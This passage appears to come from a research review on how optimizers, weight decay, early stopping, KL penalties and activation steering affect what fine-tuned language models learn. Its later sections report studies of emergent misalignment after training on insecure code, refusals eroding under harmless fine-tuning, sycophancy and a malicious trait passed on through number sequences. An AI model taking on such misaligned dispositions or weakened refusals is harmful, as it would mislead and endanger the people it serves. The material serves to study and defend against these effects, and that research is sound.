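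Muon keeps only the running average of the gradient and treats each matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into directions, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern with a certain strength. In the example, the strengths are 9 for the pattern (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), and Muon sets both to 1.

| Optimizer, first step | Rows of the update | Effect on (1, 1) | Effect on (1, −1) |
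|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | (9, 9) | (1, −1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

In practice, Muon approximates the decomposition with a few matrix multiplications. Qu and colleagues note that developers typically use Muon alongside Adam, which trains the biases and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). Comparisons of Muon with Adam therefore usually compare a mixture of the two with Adam alone.

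### The early case against Adam

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, argued that adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step by its past gradients, can fit the training data as well as SGD and still do worse on new data. They built a classification problem in which SGD makes no errors on new examples, while Adam and two similar methods label every new example positive. They also trained real networks five times per method, with a separate search for each method's learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, SGD had a test error of 7.65% and the best adaptive method had 9.60%. By the end, the adaptive methods were also doing worse on the training images, so this result doesn't compare the methods at equal training loss. A sentence-parsing task is better evidence, because Adam had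 one of the best training curves but the worst score on held-out sentences.

The claim has not held up as a general rule. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) attributed the failure in the constructed problem to Adam's sign-like steps, not to adaptive scaling as such. Changing how weight decay is applied also helped. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales it along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW, a later version, shrinks the weights directly instead, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often improves generalization. The same paper tuned each optimizer's learning rate separately and tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs. SGD beat Adam with a convolutional network, and Adam beat SGD with a transformer. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), SGD and Adam tie at 92% validation accuracy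 under a learning-rate schedule, but SGD reaches only 80% at a fixed learning rate. Tuning can evidently matter more than the choice of optimizer, and the better choice depends on the architecture.

### Equal error, different predictions

Two models can have the same error and make different mistakes. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, looked for this in forecasts of how much S&P 500 stock prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the twelve combinations, and trained each combination with 13 seeds. On 564,795 held-out observations, 59 of the 66 comparisons between combinations showed no statistically significant difference in error. This does not show that the errors are equal, and only 31 comparisons passed a test for being within 0.005 of each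 other, where typical errors were around 0.58.

In the most informative test, Cortesi and colleagues compared optimizers in pairs, using three sets of starting weights and giving both optimizers the same weights and data order each time. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In one recurrent architecture, the Adam networks relied mostly on recent days, while the Muon networks also gave weight to a band of days further back.

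This study meets the fairness requirements better than most, with near-equal error, separate tuning and many seeds. But the tuning included weight decay, so some of the difference may come from weight decay rather than the update rule. The task is also very noisy. A simple linear model with hand-chosen averages of past volatility beat all twelve networks, so many different functions were about equally good. The one exception among the twelve comparisons was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the comparison closest to current language models.

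In language-model pretraining, by contrast, changing the optimizer can have little effect on which texts a model predicts better than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained models of up to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon. Within each model size, all six started from the same weights and used the same data, each with its own tuned learning rate. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the small Adam and Muon models differed by a nearly constant 0.07 across 20,480 batches of new text. The researchers measured this consistency with a concordance score, which is 1 when two models' losses differ only by a constant. Every optimizer scored above 0.95 against Adam after 2,000 steps, even in the worst of ten seeds. When they kept Adam but replaced the web text with academic papers or computer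 code, the score never reached 0.95.

This is the strongest evidence here that data matter more than the optimizer, but it has limits as evidence about behavior. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Two models could both give that token a probability of 0.5 while one spreads the rest over polite alternatives and the other over insults. Averaging over batches can also hide differences on individual tokens. Finally, agreement between optimizers was weakest on unfamiliar inputs, where dispositions matter most. When Zhang and colleagues tested the web-trained models, the pattern weakened on papers and code and did not clearly appear on random tokens.

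The two studies are compatible. Web text is plentiful and constrains a model more than a noisy financial series does, much as the volume hypothesis would suggest. Fine-tuning datasets are usually small, so the optimizer could matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

### Training data that two rules can explain

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built tasks in which two rules fit the training data. In one, every picture of a handwritten digit also contained a bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer, so a network could learn to use either the digit or the pixel. The researchers tested the networks on pictures where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

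The explanation comes from simplified networks whose training can be analyzed mathematically. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later. Muon gives every direction the same strength, so it learns all the patterns at the same rate. With a faint pixel, the digit is the stronger pattern and SGD concentrates on it. If this explanation is right, a brighter pixel should reverse the ranking, and it did, with Muon doing better than SGD on digits without a pixel.

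In another task, seven input sources each had their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to pass the numbers on to seven outputs. Training covered 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fit these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave correct answers on the other 35. A small transformer showed a similar difference after learning to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, it did almost as well as on steps of 2 if it had been trained with SGD, but poorly if it had been trained with Muon.

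In these experiments, the optimizer clearly determines which rule a network learns when the data allow more than one. But the experiments use toy problems, designed so that one simple rule covers every case. Most of them also compare SGD with Muon, while the practical choice for a language model is between Adam and Muon because, as Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD.

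Muon sometimes does better than other optimizers on unfamiliar inputs. Ruan and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur or bad weather, and language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result in every setting, across three seeds. But they trained the models for the same amount, not to the same loss, and Muon lowers the loss faster, so some of its advantage may be that its models had learned more by the time training stopped.

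Pascanu and colleagues support their position paper with small experiments on handwritten digits, using Shampoo, an older optimizer that, like Muon, works on whole matrices. They trained a network on three scrambled versions of the digits in turn, with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. Each optimizer had its own settings, but all three started from the same weights in each of ten runs. The networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three versions at the end, because they forgot the earlier versions less. In a second test, they trained on two digits at a time and discarded each pair's images before moving to the next. Networks trained with Adam ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix this.

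Pascanu and colleagues argue that Shampoo forgets less because its internal representations use fewer dimensions, leaving more room for later tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's representations use more dimensions than Adam's (an effective rank of 16.0 against 11.1 in a small language model), and they give this as one reason Muon's models adapt better to new tasks. Both explanations could be right, since the networks and tasks differ, but the number of dimensions alone is not a reliable sign of good behavior. Pascanu and colleagues fairly describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. They also used test error to decide when to stop training, which makes the exact accuracies less trustworthy.

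Their other example is an optimizer designed to produce sparse networks. It multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size, so weights near zero hardly move. The trained network tends to rely on a few large weights, and a developer can delete the small ones with little loss of accuracy. Training converges more slowly, which the researchers consider acceptable in exchange for a property the developer wants.

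### Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers pretrained most openly available language models with Adam, so anyone who fine-tunes one with Muon switches optimizers partway through training. To study the effects of this switch, Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, tuning them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text with both optimizers, took the best result from a range of learning rates, and averaged over three seeds.

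The table gives the final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. Lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon with LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam with LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights are trainable, fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gives the better result in both columns, which rules out the explanation that one optimizer is better at fine-tuning in general. LoRA narrows the gap between the optimizers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. On the Adam-pretrained model, the gap narrows because LoRA worsens the results of both optimizers, Adam's more than Muon's. LoRA improves the mismatched optimizer's result only on the Muon-pretrained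 model, from 0.739 to 0.733.

Qu and colleagues also measured forgetting in Meta's Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam. They fine-tuned it on mathematics, then tested it on five benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. The original model averaged 63.5%. Fine-tuning all weights lowered this to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon, while LoRA lowered it to 57.7% with Adam and 56.9% with Muon. When all weights were trained, the Muon model also learned less mathematics, reaching 57.4% accuracy against 61.7% for Adam, so learning more cannot explain its greater forgetting. The effect of the optimizer is small, though. Fine-tuning all weights with Adam lowered the benchmark average by 6.7 points, and using Muon instead lowered it by another 1.4.

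The design is no longer crossed at this size, because Qu and colleagues had no 7-billion-parameter model pretrained with Muon. The result could reflect switching optimizers after pretraining, or Muon could be worse at learning mathematics from a small dataset regardless of the pretraining optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found signs of both in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*.

Researchers pretrained the small model GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, instruction-following and code. They tried many learning rates for every method and saved checkpoints during training, so they could compare how little the model forgot for a given amount of learning. This is fairer than comparing single finished runs. For both versions, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on all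 three datasets. With SGD, the model learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot considerably more. On Llama 2-7B, which they fine-tuned only on mathematics, Adam again gave the best trade-off.

Liu and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and x is the layer's input when the model reads its old training text, then

forgetting ≈ ½ × the average of ‖ΔW·x‖².

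A model forgets when the weight change alters its outputs on old text. Pretraining with AdamW produces inputs x with a few large entries and many near zero, while pretraining with Muon spreads the values more evenly. Under strong assumptions about these patterns, the researchers prove that an update from the same optimizer family used in pretraining causes close to the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning. The measured activations roughly fit the assumptions, but the proof ignores constant factors, so it cannot predict the size of the advantage.

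The two studies seem to disagree about LoRA, mostly because of the learning rate. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA checkpoint, there was a checkpoint from training all weights that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. LoRA forgets less than training all weights when both use the learning rate that is best for learning the new task, but training all weights at a lower rate can reduce forgetting even more. LoRA may still help someone who has to use a mismatched optimizer, the case that most interested Qu and colleagues.

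Using Muon throughout did not solve the problem for mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the Muon version of GPT-2 had a much lower loss on mathematical text than the AdamW version, 3.20 against 3.51. After fine-tuning, its trade-off between learning and forgetting was slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suspected that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with the tokens in random order, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Given 128 tokens of a training sequence, the Muon model reproduced the next eight exactly in 12.2% of shuffled sequences and 44.8% of normal ones. The corresponding figures were 7.0% and 49.8% for the AdamW model, and 1.3% and 60.3% for the SGD model.

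The training losses differed widely (1.14 for Muon, 1.44 for AdamW and 2.31 for SGD), so part of the difference on shuffled text may only mean that Muon was further along in training. But that would not explain why Muon did worst on the normal text. This result agrees with the counting and pairing tasks, in which Muon fit the training examples without finding the rule behind them.

### From these measurements to honesty

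The experiments described here measured error, retained knowledge and how predictions respond to inputs. A change in any of these can look like a change in character without being one. A model that gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol because it has forgotten the right one has become less accurate, but it is not lying. To show that an optimizer affects honesty, a researcher would first have to ask each model neutral questions to find out what it knows. The researcher could then repeat the questions that model got right in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as a conversation with a user who insists on a wrong figure.

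The pixel experiment suggests how the optimizer might affect a model's dispositions. If the true answer in a fine-tuning dataset is always also the answer the user hopes for, "tell the truth" and "please the user" both fit the data perfectly, just as the digit and the pixel did. To find out whether the optimizer affects which rule a model learns, researchers could train one model on such data with Adam and another with Muon, then test both on questions where the truth is unwelcome.

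The comparison would have to meet the same fairness requirements as the others, and the result would have to hold for other models and datasets. Brightening one pixel reversed the ranking of SGD and Muon, so a result from a single dataset could easily be misleading about which optimizer makes models more honest.

The forgetting results suggest that a mismatched optimizer might also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, since the model learns these during training and could lose them along with its common sense. Benchmarks of general knowledge and losses on old text do not measure whether refusals fade at the same rate. An effect as small as the 1.4 points in Llama 2-7B would also be hard to detect against the nine-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw in their most extreme case.

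## Experiments that change learning rate, stopping time or regularization

Lowering the learning rate, stopping training sooner or adding a regularization penalty usually makes a model learn less from its data, and that alone may make it look safer. The model might instead learn the task just as well but pick up different behavior along with it, which would be a more interesting result.

The two-weight model whose only training example was the input (2, 1) illustrates the first possibility. Gradient descent moves its weights in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Stopping halfway or applying the L2 penalty of strength 5 leaves them at (1, 0.5), a weaker version of the same solution.

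Early stopping can be more selective when the data contain several patterns. Suppose weight a controls how well a model does its task, weight b controls an unwanted side effect, and the loss is 10(a − 1)² + (b − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent closes 20% of the remaining gap in a but only 2% of the gap in b. After ten steps from zero, a is 0.89, b is 0.18 and the loss has fallen by 93%. Stopping there gives most of the task performance with little of the side effect. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps gives almost the same weights, because both runs follow nearly the same path.

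Researchers can plot a behavior against training loss or task skill to tell whether a setting changes what a model learns or only how far training progresses. If runs with different settings all fall on one curve, the settings only determine how far along the curve each run gets. If one setting gives better behavior at the same loss and skill, it has changed what the model learned.

### Weight decay

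In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table, such as division modulo 97 (where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96), and tested them on the missing entries. The networks soon got the training entries right but did badly on the rest. Much later, in one case after about a thousand times as many steps as it took to learn the training entries, they got the missing entries right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking and found that weight decay was particularly effective at promoting it.

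The usual explanation is that a network can fit the table's training entries almost perfectly either by memorizing each one or by computing the rule behind them all, and that memorizing takes larger weights. Once the network gets the training entries right, the gradient is weak, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which slowly favors the rule. The strength of the weight decay affects when the network switches from memorizing to computing the rule.

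Language models usually see each pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied how weight decay during pretraining affects later fine-tuning, rather than memorization. They pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with AdamW, varying only the weight decay. They trained most of the models on 20 tokens per parameter and one group on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks, five tests of language and common sense, and one safety task.

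The usual weight decay coefficient for language models is 0.1. At a constant learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that receives no further gradient updates shrinks to 67% of its value after 10,000 steps. With a coefficient of 1.0 it shrinks to 2%, so a model retains much less of what it learned early in training unless later text reinforces it.

In all four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best average results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, although in three of the groups a lower value (0.5 or 0.6) had given the lowest pretraining loss. Pretraining loss and fine-tuned performance disagreed more sharply in the group trained on more text. Weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning, and 0.3 was the best value. The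 advantage of stronger decay therefore can't come from a better fit to the pretraining text.

That last comparison is less tightly controlled than the others, since the model with a setting of 0.1 came from an earlier project. But models pretrained with stronger weight decay still did better when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, weight decay and batch size in fine-tuning.

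To look for a mechanism, Han and colleagues also measured how models changed with stronger weight decay. A simple linear classifier could identify the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing the text). The matrices that determine which tokens attend to which others became simpler, with about half the effective rank at a decay setting of 1.0. The gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text also shrank. Each of these changes could make a model easier to adapt, but Han and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational because they could not change one property while holding the others fixed.

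Most of these results are about skill, but the safety task is closer to disposition. Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe behavior, then tested it on 100 harmful requests. They report that stronger weight decay in pretraining also improved results on this task. However, a model that learns safe behavior more readily might also learn harmful behavior more readily, and none of the experiments included harmful training data. They also found that the more adaptable models sometimes kept less of their earlier ability, so safety training might wear off faster in them too.

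### Stopping early on harmful examples

Emergent misalignment resembles grokking in that behavior far from the training data can change after the model has learned its task. In emergent misalignment, the change is for the worse, so a developer would want to stop training before it happens. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also compared it to grokking.

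Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained control versions on secure code. Each model completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers called a model misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than its control.

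Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds tested. Another three did so with one seed, for a total of seven affected runs. In each of these runs, the researchers looked for the last saved checkpoint with no significant misalignment. They measured task skill by how insecure the model's code was on held-out problems, and expressed it as a share of the total change over the run. In five of the seven runs, the last safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill. In the other two it had 87% and 75%.

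In training runs of about 40 steps, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 36 for another model. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had 97% of its final skill, and at step 12 with the other, when it had 75%. A developer therefore couldn't rely on stopping after a fixed number of steps and would have to test for misalignment during training.

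The definition of a safe checkpoint is also lenient, because a small difference could go unnoticed with 720 completions per model. The researchers used the same scores to choose each checkpoint and to declare it safe, so some checkpoints may have passed by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoints on new questions would have been a better check.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The gap in alignment score between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, and the remaining gap was statistically significant.

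Truthfulness did not always decline at the same time as the broader alignment score. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 13 runs got significantly worse, and stopping early avoided this in 11 of them with little loss of skill. Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before the unwanted behavior. In the other two runs, the model became less truthful first, and by the last safe checkpoint one had learned 6% of the task and the other had learned none of it.

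### Equal skill is not equal loss

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) seems to contradict the claim that careful training settings can avoid emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under many learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some periodically returned it to a high value, and some raised and lowered it in cycles. The researchers looked for a pair of runs in which the run with lower training loss also had the better alignment score.

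*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared 29 schedules and found none that had meaningfully better alignment than another while reaching similar or lower loss. With only 24 test questions, some pairs of schedules differed by 16 points on a 100-point alignment scale. With 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest gap was 1.5 points. This is what one would expect if the early gaps were noise, since the largest of several hundred differences is likely to be big by chance when each score is imprecise. On the larger test, loss and alignment were closely related across the runs, with a correlation of 0.84.

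The two studies measure progress differently, which probably explains most of the apparent conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein measured task skill, which can level off while the loss is still falling. Suppose a model gives the first token of an insecure line a probability of 0.5, more than any other token. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss on the token falls from 0.69 to 0.11, but a user who always takes the most likely token gets the same one. A model stopped at step 8 can therefore write code as insecure as the finished model's while having a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues would not count that model as an exception, because they only looked for better alignment at equal or lower loss.

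On this reading, a model stopped early has learned nearly as much of the skill, even though its loss shows less progress. Early stopping is therefore still useful to a developer who wants the skill and doesn't need the model to reproduce the training examples word for word. Schreiber and Goldstein's own results on reckless medical advice fit this account. They measured progress by loss in that experiment, and no model that had made 90% of its progress was free of misalignment.

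The reconciliation is plausible but not proven, because the two studies used different models, data and tests. The loss at each safe checkpoint in the coding runs would settle the question, but Schreiber and Goldstein do not report it. The negative result from the schedules is also narrow, because all the runs used LoRA on one model and one dataset, and runs with the same peak learning rate often had very similar training curves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found meaningfully different solutions to compare. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of optimizers or weight decay, which could lead to solutions that a change of schedule does not reach.

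Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment from forming or only hides it. They gave their models system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged bad behavior. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time when told to be evil, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. This suggests that most of the misalignment had not formed. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under three such prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. It had already learned much of the behavior, even though it had looked safe on ordinary prompts.

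### Training settings for harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model less safe, as Fraser and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary questions and answers. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and responses, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. The model responded unsafely to 15.96% of these requests after training with a standard recipe, and to 4.62% after training with the best settings they found.

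The researchers varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the number of batches whose gradients are added together before each update. Lower learning rates and larger effective batches generally preserved more safety. Lower learning rates could have this effect because the model learns less, so the researchers trained some of those runs for longer. In one comparison, the unsafe rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed about the same or improved.

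MT-Bench is a weak check on how much the model learned from Dolly, because the starting model could already follow instructions and a run that changed it very little could still score well. It is therefore unclear whether the tuned runs learned the same material with fewer side effects or just stayed closer to the original model. Loss on held-out Dolly examples would have been a more direct test of learning.

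The safety measure is also crude, because it counts a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". On a stricter test, in which a judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, the average also improved, from 1.59 to 1.34. On prompts written to trick models into misbehaving, the rate of harmful responses fell less, from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tuned model also did worse on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.8% against 80.5% for the standard recipe.

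Kim and colleagues then propose averaging the model's weights over the course of training. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, make a second copy of the original weights.
2. Update the working weights in the usual way on a batch of data.
3. Replace each weight in the second copy with η times its old value plus (1 − η) times the current working weight, where η is a number between 0 and 1.
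4. Repeat the last two steps until training ends, then use the second copy as the finished model.

If a weight starts at 2 and the first update moves it to 3, an η of 0.25 gives an average of 2.75, and an η of 0.99 gives 2.01. The averaged weights therefore lag the working weights, and a larger η increases the lag.

Averaging reduced the unsafe rate on Dolly to 2.70%, with a slightly lower MT-Bench score than the standard recipe (4.33 against 4.46). On Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions, the unsafe rate fell from 18.46% to 3.08% and the score rose from 4.98 to 5.38. Mixing in safety examples, which requires extra data, gave higher unsafe rates than averaging, at 4.81% on Dolly and 9.81% on Alpaca.

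The results are impressive, but the formula doesn't explain them well. The paper gives η as 0.1 in its description of the experiments and 0.25 in its comparison of settings. Even at 0.25, the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps, so the finished model should be almost identical to one trained without averaging. If the optimizer instead continues each step from the averaged weights, averaging has roughly the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 25%. Neither version should keep a model close to its original weights over hundreds of steps. The method may well work, but other researchers would need to reproduce it with the exact implementation before drawing conclusions about why.

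The researchers' more basic idea, that safety suffers when the weights change too much, has better support. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to a chat model's weights, its refusals disappeared while its general ability declined only slowly. Random noise contains nothing harmful for a model to learn, so some of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data could come from weakening the effects of earlier training. In that case, gentler settings would limit the damage by changing the model less.

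Distance is only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, a third instruction dataset, produced no unsafe responses, and with 50,000 examples only 0.19% of responses were unsafe. Training settings matter most when the data are the kind that erodes safety.

### KL penalties and a direct contrast with extra data

A developer can also penalize a model directly for moving away from its original behavior. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a KL penalty to SFT:

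loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ · KL divergence between the new model and the original,

where λ sets the strength. They computed the divergence on the training examples themselves, comparing the two models' probabilities for each next token, so the method needs no additional data.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then compared a KL penalty with several other defenses. One penalized changes in the model's activations. Another, persona steering, added an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removed it afterward. A third used a system prompt describing the model as an evil assistant, but only during training. The remaining defenses mixed in harmless examples amounting to 5% of the data, chosen either at random or by a scoring method.

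To find harmless answers that distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, the scoring method compares an aligned model's loss on each answer with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and selects the answers with the largest relative gap. Kaczér and colleagues excluded refusals because training on many of them made the model's other answers less coherent.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. A good defense lowers the first column of figures but not the second, which shows whether the model still learned the narrow task.

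| Defense | What it changes | General questions | Questions in the training field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | Procedure | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on changed activations | Procedure | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona steering | Procedure | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| "Evil" system prompt in training | Data | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| 5% harmless data, random | Data | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| 5% harmless data, selected | Data | 1.0 | 36.3 |

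The KL penalty removed 92% of the misalignment on general questions, but it removed 46% of what the model was supposed to learn. The selected data removed slightly more of the general misalignment and left the narrow task intact. In this comparison, a small change to the data altered what the model learned, while the KL penalty at least partly reduced how much it learned.

The penalty may also have had a selective effect, because general misalignment fell much further than misalignment in the training field. Kaczér and colleagues did not include the run needed to test this, which would omit the penalty and stop when the model gave bad answers in the training field as often as the penalized model did. If that run also produced little general misalignment, the penalty would be doing no more than early stopping does.

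The ranking of the defenses is also somewhat uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, general misalignment was 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with the selected data, compared with 30.3% without a defense. But the penalty again more than halved misalignment in the training field, from 44.4% to 18.7%, whereas the selected data left it at 40.7%. With the smaller model, the penalty also kept the share of incoherent general answers to 1.3%, compared with 13.4% with the selected data and 18.1% with no defense.

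A KL penalty can block harmless learning too. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while SFT with the KL penalty stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their normal meanings, the penalized model scored 48.2% and the ordinary one 37.0%.

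A short calculation shows why the penalty most affects unfamiliar answers. Assume that each token is a choice between the right answer and everything else, that the divergence is KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the original model, and that λ is 0.1. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives it 99.96%, so the penalty hardly matters. If the original probability is one in a million, the best value is about 69%, and a ten-token answer made of such tokens would be right only about 2% of the time. The swapped symbols are harmless, but the penalty on them is large because the original model gave them very low probability.

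Realistic tasks may not hit this limit often. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the KL penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%. The effect also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a small RL experiment on school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left it below its starting accuracy.

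### Constraints aimed at one kind of change

A KL penalty penalizes every change in the model's outputs, including changes the developer wants. More selective methods, which restrict only the changes linked to an unwanted trait, are the best candidates for changing what a model learns without changing the data.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the fact that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. Researchers first identify directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning they remove those directions from the activations by replacing an activation x with

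x − (x·v)v,

where v is a direction of length 1. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Since the model can't use the removed directions to reduce its loss, training has to find another way to fit the examples. The researchers stop removing the directions once training is over.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested, and gave a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than early stopping. The fine-tuning examples were unchanged. If the model still learned to write insecure code to a similar degree, the constraint changed what it learned, not just how much. But someone has to find and interpret the directions separately for each model.

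Persona steering adds a direction representing the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, so the weights don't need to shift toward that trait to fit the bad examples. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments on insecure code, it had the clearest selective effect of any procedural defense. General misalignment fell from 4.01% to 0.08%, while the rate of misaligned answers to coding questions barely changed, from 51.6% to 51.3%.

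The effect did not occur with every dataset. With bad legal advice, steering reduced misaligned answers in the training field from 22.7% to 3.9%, so the model had mostly failed to learn the task. Suppressing an evil persona probably interferes less with learning to write insecure code because that task depends less on the persona than giving harmful advice does. In the RL experiment on arithmetic, steering at the same strength reduced accuracy to 38.3%, well below the model's starting accuracy.

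*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) tested a targeted penalty in a setting where the task and the trait are easier to separate. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a hidden trait generates seemingly unrelated data, and a "student" model trained on those data acquires the trait. Here, a system prompt made the teacher malicious before it generated sequences of numbers. After SFT on the numbers, 29.55% of the student's valid answers to test questions were misaligned.

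The student learns the trait because the teacher's prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. On average, the sequences are a little more likely under the malicious prompt than under a neutral one. A single example has a tiny and unreliable effect on the student, but the effects add up over many updates.

To limit this, the researchers measured the student's probabilities for a fixed set of test answers and combined them into one number, d, which rises as the student comes to resemble a model with the malicious prompt. They then added this penalty to the loss:

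λ · [max(0, d − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − d)²].

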